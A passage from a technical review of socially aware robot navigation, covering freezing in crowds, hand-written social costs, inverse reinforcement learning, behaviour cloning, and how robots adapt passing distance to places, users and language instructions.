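The method also treats places where nobody walked as forbidden. But a newcomer circling a group has little reason to walk through the middle of it, whether or not anyone would mind. The researchers compared their costs with Kirby's on recordings of a robot joining a group. Their own costs mostly stayed below 0.05 and rose when the robot came too close to someone, while Kirby's varied between about 0.1 and 0.9 and were harder to interpret. The clearer pattern makes it easier to choose a threshold, but the lower values matter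 little because a planner can multiply the costs by any weight.

### The freezing robot problem

All these costs assume that an acceptable path exists, but in a crowd there may be none. When a crowd gets too complex, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*.

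Suppose people 50 centimetres wide stand in an even grid, and a robot 60 centimetres wide must keep 40 centimetres of clearance on both sides. It needs 1.9 metres between the centres of neighbouring people, so it runs out of paths at about 0.28 people per square metre. At one person per square metre, the gaps are only 50 centimetres wide, so even with no clearance the robot can't get through unless someone moves.

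The problem is worse when people are moving, because a robot that isn't sure how someone will walk has to allow for a range of positions that grows with time. If its estimate of a person's speed could be off by half a metre per second, after four seconds the person could be two metres from where the robot expects them. With a dozen people, the areas the robot has to allow for soon cover the floor.

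Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction of where people will walk isn't enough, because the robot also needs to know how they will respond to it. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, it would still be stuck facing a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, because their predicted paths leave no opening. In reality, they would let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

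Soft costs, which discourage a path without forbidding it, are less likely to make a robot freeze than hard limits. Lu used them because a hard limit wide enough to be polite would have blocked his hallway completely. But they don't account for people stepping aside, so the robot may take a long detour or drive much too close to someone.

### Planning for people who make room

Trautman's own answer was joint prediction, which forecasts the paths of the robot and the people together. The program first predicts each path separately. It then makes combinations in which two parties come close less likely. For every pair at every moment, it multiplies the probability by

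1 − α·exp(−d/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h controls the safety margin and α controls its strength. If α is 1, the factor is zero when two parties are in the same spot and approaches one when they are far apart. The most likely combination is usually one in which everybody gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then calculates everything again.

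In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several planners in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, and it completed 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, the best joint planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements without expecting cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

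This is strong evidence that expecting cooperation helps, because the diners were real and followed no script. Some diners may have cooperated for the sake of the operator, who had to stay within a few metres of the robot. Their cooperation also depended on noticing the robot. The first version was almost invisible in a crowd, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

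Joint prediction has two drawbacks of its own. First, it can take a lot of computation. If the robot can pass each person on the left or the right, there are 2ⁿ ways past n people, or 1,024 for ten. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) explores efficient ways to search such a divided set of choices. Second, someone has to decide how much cooperation the robot should expect. A robot gets stuck if it expects too little and pushes people out of its way if it expects too much. The right amount may differ between places, as the late swerves on the American and Israeli campuses suggest, so a setting that works in a Californian cafeteria may be too pushy elsewhere.

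Other approaches avoid modelling cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the area where the robot is likely to freeze, and steers round it. This works if there is a way round, which a corridor doesn't offer. Engineers can also let the costs relax when space is short. Melo and Moreno (2022), in *Socially Reactive Navigation Models for Mobile Robots*, adjust the size of personal and group space to the arrangement of the group and the room available. Pedestrians at the ACME sites likewise left less room at the sides in corridors than in the open. The engineer still has to choose how fast the costs relax, and a robot that relaxes them too readily will crowd people in every busy corridor.

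### Strengths and gaps of written rules

Engineers still write social costs by hand. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses costs that penalize a robot for coming too close, approaching from directly behind, passing on the wrong side, leaving an oncoming person too little time, cutting in front of someone or splitting a group. It uses these costs to produce example paths for training another planner.

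The main advantage of a handwritten list of social costs is that anyone can inspect it, which learned planners rarely allow. If a visitor complains that the robot came too close, an engineer can look up which costs applied and work out why the robot chose that path. Before the robot arrives, a hospital could also check that it will keep left.

Handwritten rules also need little data. Kirby's Gaussians can run before the robot has encountered any people, and an engineer who prefers measurements to guesses can use something like the Eindhoven comfort curves, which required only 41 participants.

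Hand-written costs can also provide guarantees, but only where the engineer sets a hard limit. If every cell within 30 centimetres of a detected person is forbidden, the planner will not choose a path through those cells, although the person may still step towards the robot. A soft cost gives no such guarantee, because the planner will still choose a path close to the person if the detour around them is long enough.

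The radii of the zones are a weaker point. Schaible and colleagues take them from Hall's distances, about 0.5, 1.2 and 3.7 metres, and describe this as better than arbitrary tuning. But Hall called these distances a first approximation sixty years ago, and robots now use them to pass strangers.

Rules that work separately can also fail in combination. Schaible and colleagues ran the planner with the hand-written costs in 500 simulated scenes, with the group rule at its strongest. The robot spent only 1% of its time inside groups, but it failed to reach its goal within the time limit in 26% of the scenes. The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, so none of them made room for it.

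Costmaps also represent the passage of time badly, as Lu points out. A closed door looks the same on a costmap whether it will open in two seconds or stay shut all night, and a person looks the same whether or not they are about to step aside. A nurse would wait for a person who was about to move, but turn back from a door that was going to stay shut.

The weights k and w are the hardest numbers to set by hand. An engineer has to decide how much crowding justifies a metre of detour, and people who make that trade-off every day in corridors can't say how they make it. Some researchers instead infer the weights from recordings, because people's paths may reveal the trade-off.

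## Social costs and policies learned from demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded paths to infer the costs that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains a program to copy the movements without inferring costs.

### From recorded paths to weights

Many different cost functions can explain the same recorded paths, which is one reason Baghi and Dudek (2021) call the problem ill-posed in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if every path had zero cost, all paths would be equally good and any recording would fit. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a way to choose among these cost functions, and many roboticists who work on crowds have used it since.

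An engineer first picks features, which are quantities a program can compute for any path, such as its length or how near it comes to other people. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A handwritten cost has the same form, but here the engineer leaves the weights unset at this stage.

The method then assumes that people usually take cheap paths but not always. The probability of a path x is

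P(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the list of features, θ is the list of weights, and θ·f(x) is the cost. Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A path that costs 1 less than another is 2.7 times as likely. Many other formulas could reproduce the average features of the recorded paths. This one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads the probability as evenly as those averages allow and so adds no further preferences of its own.

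To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and works out the average features it would expect if people followed the formula. It compares these with the averages in the recordings. If it expects more nearness to others than people showed, nearness must cost more than it assumed, so it raises that weight:

new weight = old weight + step × (expected feature − observed feature)

*Robot navigation from human demonstration* (2022) gives the same rule with the subtraction reversed, because it uses rewards instead of costs.

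Suppose there are two ways past a visitor standing in a corridor. The close one has a nearness of 3, and the wide one has a nearness of 1 but is half a metre longer. Of 100 people, 80 take the wide one, so the observed nearness averages 1.4. The table shows how the program learns the weight on nearness, with a step size of 0.5 and the weight on extra length held at 1 per metre.

| Round | Weight on nearness | Predicted share going wide | Expected nearness |
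|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38% | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 68% | 1.63 |
| Last | 0.94 | 80% | 1.40 |

The program stops when expected and observed nearness agree. The calculation is easy with two paths, but in a real building the expected value is an average over every path a person could have taken, and estimating it takes most of the computing time.

### Learning sides and distances together

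In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) applied the method to whole encounters. Like Trautman's joint prediction, their model assigns a probability to the combined paths of everyone involved, including the robot. Its features are travel time, speed, acceleration, and nearness to other people and to walls.

Kretzschmar and colleagues learned the choice of side separately from the exact path. Small changes to a path can widen a pass from 40 to 50 centimetres, but they cannot move it from the left to the right without a collision on the way. The model first gives a probability to each combination of sides, then to the paths within it. One feature for the first step is the angle through which the line between two people turns as they pass. This angle is positive on one side and negative on the other, so its learned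 weight measures the local preference for a side. Another feature counts how often someone walks through a group. The researchers say the model can learn cultural preferences for a side, but they did not compare countries.

The researchers recorded four people for an hour in an area of 11 by 8 metres. The participants read and memorised newspaper articles at numbered spots and all changed places at a signal, so that they kept getting in each other's way. A second dataset covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On both datasets, the learned model predicted paths outside its training data better than the social force model did, even after the researchers had fitted the social force model to the same data.

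Ten people then watched animated paths and judged whether a human or a computer had produced each one. They judged 79% of the real paths to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's and 35% of the social force model's. This is good evidence that the learned paths look natural from above, but it doesn't show that people would be comfortable meeting a robot that moved this way.

In a simulation, the learned model kept at least 34 centimetres from two pedestrians on average and was never blocked. A conventional planner came within 16 centimetres when set to stay 20 centimetres away. When set to stay 80 centimetres away, it found no path in 60% of the time steps and moved at half the learned model's speed. The test somewhat favours the learned model, which relies on pedestrians cooperating, because the pedestrians were recordings of people making room for a third person and so were certain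 to cooperate.

Modelling everyone together seems to matter most in crowds. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* that a version of inverse reinforcement learning that modelled people together was more than twice as good in a dense crowd as one that modelled each person alone.

### The engineer still chooses the features

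A robot cannot learn to respect queues, however much data it has, if none of its features distinguishes a queue from five people standing about. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) complained that researchers usually picked features ad hoc, without checking how much the choice mattered. They compared two learning algorithms and several sets of features in large simulations. According to Baghi and Dudek's summary, learned weights outperformed hand-tuned ones.

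That result is less impressive because the pedestrian data were also simulated, as Fahad, Chen and Guo note in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*. Simulated pedestrians follow costs or forces that someone specified. Recovering those is a fair test of an algorithm, but it shows little about what real people mind.

Fahad and colleagues used data from real pedestrians and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent costs that a weighted sum cannot, such as a penalty for closeness that applies only at high speed. However, an engineer can no longer read the weights off a list.

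Even a program that learns from demonstration can rely on distances chosen by hand. Baghi and Dudek trained a neural network on recordings of pedestrians on a campus and a pavement. Its features measure the risk of collision using two circles, with radii of 0.65 and 1 metre, which the researchers set. To train the network, they deleted one pedestrian from a recording and put a simulated robot in that person's place. The other pedestrians still followed their recorded paths, so the network could not learn how they would react to a robot that came too close.

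### Copying movements directly

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A program learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the robot's sensors recorded at each moment of a demonstration. The method doesn't require features, a cost function or an average over possible paths.

But a cloned policy can only do what demonstrators did in situations that looked similar, whereas a planner with a learned cost can search for a new path when someone leaves a trolley in the corridor. Each small mistake also takes the cloned policy further from anything the demonstrators recorded. Schaible and colleagues point out that most imitation policies settle on one way of behaving and give the operator no means of adjusting it.

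Robots that learn this way need many hours of demonstrations. SCAND, a dataset from the University of Texas at Austin, contains 8.7 hours of four people steering two robots, one wheeled and one legged, for 25 miles around the busy campus. MuSoHu contains roughly 20 hours of recordings of people walking.

Each kind of demonstration has a limitation. In SCAND, passers-by reacted to a robot, as they will to the trained robot, but the person steering it saw and moved differently from someone on foot. In MuSoHu, the demonstrators walked naturally, but the people around them reacted to another human, and people keep different distances from robots than from other people.

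### How often an ordinary planner is good enough

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* how much of the SCAND demonstrators' behaviour required social knowledge. They ran four conventional planners on the recordings, giving each a goal ten metres ahead on the demonstrator's path. Then they measured the largest gap between the planned and demonstrated paths by finding the point on either path that was furthest from the other path.

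The standard ROS planner, which has no social costs, matched the demonstrations best, staying within one metre of them in more than 80% of cases. The other three planners, including one that puts a Gaussian cost around each person, did slightly worse with their default settings. In about 5% of cases the planners strayed more than three metres from the demonstration. The researchers looked at 50 of these cases and found situations such as a queue across the robot's path, where the demonstrator had moved up carefully and relied on people to make room.

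*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation that includes the same analysis, concludes that most situations don't call for a specialised learned policy. That is reasonable for crossing a campus, where going straight ahead is often the right choice.

Matching the demonstrated path to within one metre doesn't show that the planner keeps the right distance from people, because one metre is a very loose standard for spacing. In a corridor 1.6 metres wide, the centre of a robot 60 centimetres across is never more than a metre to the side of where the demonstrator was. A planner that took the wrong side, or brushed past someone's elbow, would still count as a match. The measure also ignores speed and timing. Raj and colleagues note that the demonstrated path may not be the only acceptable one.

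They also trained a behaviour-cloning policy on SCAND. It matched held-out SCAND demonstrations better than the standard planner, but did much worse on new encounters staged in a laboratory, where the standard planner did as well as before. So they built a hybrid in which a classifier switches to the cloned policy only when it predicts that the planner will fail. The planner takes over again if the robot gets too close to an obstacle.

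People on two campuses then met the robots in person, ten for each situation, and answered questions on a five-point scale.

| Robot and situation | Standard planner | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
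| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid came first in four of the six situations and close behind the standard planner in the other two. It improved most clearly on the other methods when the wheeled robot approached someone head-on. The standard planner passed very close to people, while the cloned policy avoided them but then drifted towards the wall until the researchers stepped in. The playback test had suggested that the planner rarely needs help, but the planner got its lowest score in the situation a corridor robot meets most often. The legged robot showed no such gain, so the evidence for learning to pass people comes from one robot and ten participants.

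Marpally and colleagues repeated the playback test on ACME, their dataset from five countries, with goals five metres ahead. The gaps between planned and demonstrated paths were similar on ACME, SCAND and MuSoHu, but the planner failed to produce a path at least twice as often on ACME as on the other two. Usually this was because a pedestrian was standing on the goal, so the failures reflect crowding rather than poor social navigation.

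### Sixty centimetres by choice or for lack of room

Suppose a camera records someone passing a robot at 60 centimetres in a corridor too narrow for a wider gap. She may be content with 60 centimetres, she may want a metre, or she may always move as far away as she can. The table shows the gap she would leave in each case.

| What she wants | Room for 0.6 m | Room for 0.8 m | Room for 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
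| 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m |
| As much as possible | 0.6 m | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |

Even a thousand recordings from the narrow corridor would fit all three explanations equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind don't solve it. Recordings from the medium-width corridor rule out either the first explanation or the other two, but only recordings from the widest corridor distinguish all three.

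Inverse reinforcement learning produces a weight anyway. In the example with two paths, the weight on nearness came out as 0.94 only because the weight on extra length was fixed at 1. A weight of 3 on length and 1.44 on nearness would fit the same 80% just as well. But the two pairs give different predictions when the layout changes. If the wide route were two metres longer instead of half a metre, 47% of people would take it under the first pair of weights and 4% under the second.

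In a narrow corridor, distance from people and distance from walls are also tied together, since every centimetre further from the robot is a centimetre nearer the wall. Kretzschmar and colleagues' features for both are based on one over the squared distance. If nothing else matters, a walker with weight a on people and b on walls picks the distances d to the robot and u to the wall that minimise

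a/d² + b/u²

The cost is lowest when d/u equals the cube root of a/b. If she has 80 centimetres to divide and leaves 60 to the robot and 20 to the wall, a must be 27 times b. If she has 1.6 metres, the same weights predict that she will leave 1.2 metres to the robot. That figure comes from the formula the engineer chose, not from the recording, and a different formula fitted to the same recording could predict 60 centimetres.

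A program that learned German spacing from open areas in Bonn and American spacing from corridors in Pittsburgh could easily mistake a difference in architecture for one in culture. Recordings of the same population in spaces of several widths would help. The overhead videos in ACME partly provide these, and they show people leaving less room at their sides in corridors. But only the sites in Singapore and at the Tokyo museum supplied enough data from open areas, wide corridors and narrow corridors.

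The robot demonstrations differ in the same way. Marpally and colleagues analyzed the camera images and found that SCAND has the most open floor of the three datasets, while the tight scenes in MuSoHu are mostly empty of people. Neither dataset has many close passes where the amount of spare room is known. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a harder case, a narrow crossing with only a few demonstrations, and uses the scene's known geometry to extend them. This can teach a robot how to get through that crossing, but little about how much room people prefer when more is available.

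Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the distance themselves and asking participants to rate it, as Neggers and colleagues did in Eindhoven. Ratings are better for learning what people would prefer, while demonstrations are better for learning what they do when several things matter at once.

### Habits, norms and the person at the controls

Learned weights measure how regularly people do something, not how much anyone would mind if they didn't. If 99 of the 100 walkers in the example had gone wide, the weight on nearness would have been 2.55 instead of 0.94. A mere habit, such as the hospital staff's preference for the window side, could also produce a large weight. A norm that busy people often break would get a small weight, even if every breach annoyed someone.

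Datasets also contain few breaches to learn from. Baghi and Dudek removed paths with collisions before training, which is sensible if the aim is to copy good behaviour, but leaves the program with no examples of what people object to.

ACME records when the robot, or the person guiding it, spoke to pedestrians at four sites. In Japan, people walking with a suitcase-shaped robot said "Excuse me" when they had disturbed someone, often by making that person change course well before they came close to each other. An apology suggests that the operator thought they had imposed on someone, which a recorded path can't show, but the pedestrian may not have minded.

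How operators steer the robots also affects these records. The operators in Singapore and Spain, who drove their robots from a distance, had them speak much more often than the Japanese operators. Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the remote operators having less control. A program trained on the speech records could therefore learn to make robots talk more in Singapore than in Japan, when the difference may come from the equipment.

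Demonstrations also reflect the operator's own sense of distance, and all of SCAND's demonstrations come from four people on one American campus. If the four shared the driving equally and one of them preferred to keep well clear of strangers, about a quarter of the demonstrations might reflect that preference. To separate the influence of the operator's culture from that of the local culture, researchers would need operators from several countries to drive the same robot in the same place.

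### Trained elsewhere, tested on ACME

Marpally and colleagues also tested two navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, which learn from large collections of robot recordings to predict the next few positions from camera images. The researchers measured the distance between the end of each predicted path and the demonstrator's actual position.

| Tested on | ViNT: average final error | NoMaD: average final error |
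|---|---|---|
| SCAND | 0.46 m | 0.79 m |
| MuSoHu | 0.83 m | 1.53 m |
| ACME | 0.85 m | 1.44 m |

ViNT's error is nearly twice as large on ACME as on SCAND, but unfamiliar cultures may not be the reason. ViNT and NoMaD both had SCAND in their training data, so they were likely to do well on it. On MuSoHu, which was not collected to compare cultures, ViNT did about as badly as on ACME and NoMaD did slightly worse. New buildings, cameras and ways of moving could account for the whole gap.

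Marpally and colleagues write that ViNT performs better on MuSoHu than on ACME, but the difference in final error is two centimetres, and ViNT's errors in direction were larger on MuSoHu. The results pool all the ACME sites. Separate figures for each site would be more useful. If a model trained mostly in America did worse in Singapore than in Michigan, with similar crowds and corridors, that would be some evidence of a cultural difference.

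Programs that predict where pedestrians will walk have the same difficulty. The researchers trained several on two older and much smaller sets of pedestrian recordings. The newest, MoFlow, made 20 guesses about where each person would be 4.8 seconds later, and the closest was off by 41 centimetres on the old recordings and 59 centimetres on ACME. Without the many people in ACME who were standing still, and so were easy to predict, the error was 1.06 metres. Culture may partly explain the larger errors on ACME, but so may the crowds and the museum visitors who stopped to look at exhibits.

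One response is to train on more data. CityWalker (2025), which Marpally and colleagues cite, learns to navigate cities from web videos. Video on that scale should cover far more streets and corridors than four operators in Austin could, including passes at many widths. But to learn local spacing from it, a program would also need data on where each video was filmed and how much room the walker had.

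## Adjusting spacing to a place, a person or an instruction

Engineers usually set a robot's cost function or learned weights before it leaves the factory, without knowing whom it will meet. The people who install or use it can still change its spacing by having it count what people do on site, ask individual users what they prefer, or look up a cultural profile, or by giving it an instruction. These methods differ in who chooses the spacing and how anyone would find out it was wrong.

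### Counting what people do on site

Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, had a robotic wheelchair learn which side of a corridor people use. The wheelchair drove around buildings at the University of Michigan and tracked pedestrians with its laser scanners. Its software divided the width of each corridor into equal strips, counted how often people walked in each, and weighted its route planning toward the busy strips. It recorded positions as fractions of the corridor's width, so the counts also applied to corridors the wheelchair had never visited.

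The wheelchair then drove circuits among people who didn't know about the experiment, for about 90 minutes with the learned cost and 90 without it.

| | Without the learned cost | With the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on passes | 42 | 61 |
| Passes on the right | 59.5% | 88.5% |
| Average smallest gap | 50 cm | 52 cm |
| Wheelchair's position (0 = left wall, 1 = right wall) | 0.48 | 0.66 |
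| Pedestrians' position, seen from their own direction | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The wheelchair learned which side to take, but a separate part of the planner still set the gap based on the risk of collision. The printed formula for the learned cost gives busy strips a higher cost, which contradicts the text. This is presumably a misprint, since the wheelchair did move to the right, but anyone who copies the method should check the formula.

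Pedestrians walked 15 to 20 centimetres further to their right when the wheelchair kept right. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that the wheelchair had become easier to predict. A simpler explanation is that it left more room on that side. Either way, the robot changed the behaviour it was measuring. This does little harm when the robot is learning which side to keep to, because it strengthens a convention people already follow. It is more worrying when the robot is learning how much clearance to leave, because a robot that leaves narrow gaps will record narrow gaps, and its software may treat them as what people want.

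With this method, passers-by set the value without knowing it. If the robot kept to the wrong side, the mistake would soon become obvious because people would keep having to cross over, but a slightly too small gap could go unnoticed for months because people could still get past.

Learning which side people usually pass on may also matter less than showing early which side the robot will take. In the hallway experiment of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), 69% of encounters ended on the same side, so people had a convention. One robot picked a side at random but signalled it early, and it coordinated better with people than two robots that gave no early signal and left the choice to the person. Those two got the lowest ratings, even though they passed on the usual side 76% and 81% of the time. A robot that signals the usual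 side early might do better still.

### Blending a default with local measurements

A robot that has measured only a few passes shouldn't rely on them completely, but it shouldn't ignore them either. Johnson and Kuipers propose starting from a general norm and refining it for each building. For clearance, a standard statistical formula gives the weight the local data should get:

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

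Here n is the number of passes measured, σ is the standard deviation of gaps within one place, and τ is the standard deviation of the average gap across places. The robot uses a gap of w times the local average plus (1 − w) times the default.

Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 30 centimetres and τ is 10 centimetres, so σ²/τ² is 9. Suppose also that the default is 80 centimetres and the measured gaps average 60.

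| Passes measured | Weight on local data | Clearance used | Remaining uncertainty about the local average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10% | 78 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 9 | 50% | 70 cm | 7 cm |
| 81 | 90% | 62 cm | 3 cm |

In a busy corridor, a robot could collect 81 passes in a morning. The weights depend heavily on τ, which measures how much places differ. If τ were 0.20 metres, nine passes would already get 80% of the weight. Estimating τ requires measuring gaps in the same way at many sites, and the existing comparisons between countries are too few and too uneven for that.

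The formula also assumes that the passes are independent. If the nine passes came from three nurses who walked by three times each, and each nurse always left about the same gap, the data would contain only about as much information as three passes and should get 25% of the weight. The formula can't correct for a narrow corridor either, where the gaps depend more on the space available than on what people want.

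If the variation within a place reflects individual preferences, a robot that uses the exact local average will still be at least 30 centimetres too close or too far away for about a third of people.

### Asking individual users

In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022), researchers at the University of Bonn let 24 people draw the paths they wanted a robot to take around them. Each participant wore a headset, stood in a virtual corridor and a virtual room, and drew on the floor with a beam from a handheld controller, using a trigger to set the robot's speed. The drawing session took about 20 minutes. The researchers then trained a separate policy for each person and each environment, combining imitation with trial and error in simulation.

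The paths people drew for the robot came within 1.1 metres of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The paths also varied in shape. One participant wanted the robot to curve smoothly past within sight, while another wanted it to follow the wall.

Participants later rated their own policy as more comfortable than two standard planners, one of which had a social cost. There is only weak evidence that they preferred it because it was personalised. Everyone saw the personalised robot last, and the researchers admit that the order may have influenced the ratings. The personalised robots also kept further away and turned aside earlier than the standard planners. A single policy that stayed 1.1 metres from everyone, or another participant's policy, might have scored just as well, but the researchers tested neither.

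*Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022) extended the same group's method to people who walk around. The researchers trained a robot that saw its surroundings through a depth camera. They recorded the demonstrations themselves, about three in each of nine scenes, and did not ask users to rate the results. In one scene, the robot was supposed to keep to the side of a living room farthest from someone at the couch. When the researchers switched off its detection of people, it still took nearly the same path. They suggest that it had learned to associate the behaviour with the layout of the room rather than with the person. If so, it might pass too close to its owner after someone rearranged the furniture.

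Choosing between two example paths is easier than drawing one. Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) used such choices to tune the 12 parameters of a social force model in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*. Their program generates a batch of settings and shows videos of the resulting paths in pairs, and a person picks the better one in each pair. The program ranks the settings from these choices, then generates the next batch closer to the best ones. The researchers did the tuning themselves in four crowded scenes, each with its own goal, such as waiting to cross and going behind people. They tried 165 paths per scene, which takes a few hundred comparisons. When two paths looked alike, they could use a handwritten score to choose, and in later rounds they did so almost half the time.

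The researchers then showed videos of the results to people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 113 who had watched them properly. In two of the scenes, 77% and 81% ranked the tuned robot above one with the default settings. In the other two, 69% and 81% preferred the default. Keselman and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned preferences did not match those of the people surveyed. Some of the mismatch may come from the ranking videos, which did not mark collisions. When people rated each robot separately, with collisions marked, the tuned one was always among the best.

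Personal tuning makes the most sense when the person who chooses the spacing is also the person the robot passes. A user at home will notice if the robot comes too close and can correct it. In a hospital corridor, a manager may tune the robot to her own taste, and visitors who dislike the result have no easy way to tell her.

### Looking up a cultural profile

A robot can also start from what its designers believe about a user's culture. According to *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026), the CARESSES project built robots for the care of older people that adapt their speech and gestures to the user's cultural background. Hussain and colleagues' own robot greets visitors at conferences. It scans a visitor's badge, looks up the nationality the visitor gave at registration, and picks a greeting from a table, such as a bow and "Konnichiwa" for Japan or an offered handshake and "Guten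 Tag" for Germany. If it can't match the badge, it nods and gives a neutral greeting. The designers chose not to have it guess anyone's culture from their appearance.

The profile doesn't affect spacing, so the robot greets anyone between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away, whatever their nationality. Hussain and colleagues describe this range as consistent with Hall's social zone, but that zone runs from 1.2 to 3.7 metres. The robot is also supposed to step back from anyone closer than half a metre, but the prototype's motors move only its upper body. Nobody has tested the system with users. Its designers warn that a machine bowing to Japanese visitors may seem patronising, and suggest asking people at registration how they would like the robot to greet them.

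Also adjusting the distance for nationality would help only a little, because nationality is a poor predictor of the distance an individual prefers. By a rough estimate from the 42-country survey, using each person's national average instead of the worldwide one would reduce the typical error from about 32 centimetres to 29. Asking people on the registration form what distance they prefer could easily be more accurate.

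A robot should choose which side to pass on by local convention, not by a visitor's nationality. A Japanese visitor to Bonn will meet people who keep right and will probably try to do the same, so a robot that moved to the left for her would get in her way.

With a profile, the designer sets the spacing value in a table, which is as easy to inspect as a handwritten cost function. But if the robot keeps the wrong distance from a visitor, she may think it is clumsy and never learn that the distance was based on her nationality.

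### Giving instructions in words

Most users can tell a robot to "stay further away from me", but few can choose a weight for a social cost. Robots have been learning rules from conversation for some time. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took the humanoid robot Pepper to different places, where it learned to recognise each scene and asked a person which norms applied there.

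Newer systems use vision-language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and images and can answer questions about a picture. VLM-Social-Nav, an early example, prompts such a model to suggest how the robot should move and penalises movements that differ from the suggestion. Schaible and colleagues note that engineers can adapt this kind of planner to a different convention by rewording its prompt. OLiVia-Nav uses a large model to train a smaller one that runs faster.

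*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which large models interpret the user's preferences but do not steer the robot. A vision-language model describes the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is there. A language model turns the user's request into a written rule for scenes of that kind and adds it to a list. A second language model uses the scene description and the list to produce four numbers between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A policy trained in advance then drives the robot according to these numbers.

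The researchers told a robot to keep as far from people as possible and ran it five times in each of three places.

| Place | Average distance from people by default | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 m | 1.25 m |
| Home kitchen | 1.42 m | 2.01 m |
| Supermarket | 0.94 m | 1.23 m |

The same instruction added 24 centimetres in the office and 59 in the kitchen, so a user can ask for more room but can't predict how much she will get. The kitchen result is also hard to interpret, because the average distance there rose almost as much, to 1.94 metres, when the researchers asked for the shortest route instead.

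The system is too slow to react to someone who walks into view. It took an average of 9.6 seconds to describe the scene and another 3.3 to choose the numbers. In that time, a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 17 metres. The system suits standing instructions such as "keep well away from people in the kitchen".

The language model a designer picks can matter more than what the user says. The researchers compared four models' answers with handmade ones for 27 scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1 for distance from people, the best model was off by 0.04 on average and the worst by 0.81. An error that large can turn "keep away" into "come close". All four models are now old, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

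Users can catch some errors because the system stores each rule in plain language with an explanation. In a separate test, 24 people rated the rules written from their own requests, and the better of two models averaged 6.35 out of 7 for ease of interpretation. However, they read the rules without seeing a robot follow them. Mistakes about the scene are harder to spot because the written rule would still look correct. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the system may fail if the vision-language model misses a person or detects one who isn't there.

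### What the models know about local norms

The model needs to know local customs to follow an instruction like "be polite", but not to follow a specific one. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, concludes that such systems need to adapt to local norms and that researchers should evaluate them for comfort and acceptance in different cultures. Existing tests of cultural knowledge cover manners in general, but not how much room to leave when passing someone.

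*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ only in one behaviour or detail that matters locally. For example, a plate with four fish is an offensive gift in Japan, but one with three is harmless. Models had to classify the behaviour in each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral in that country, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

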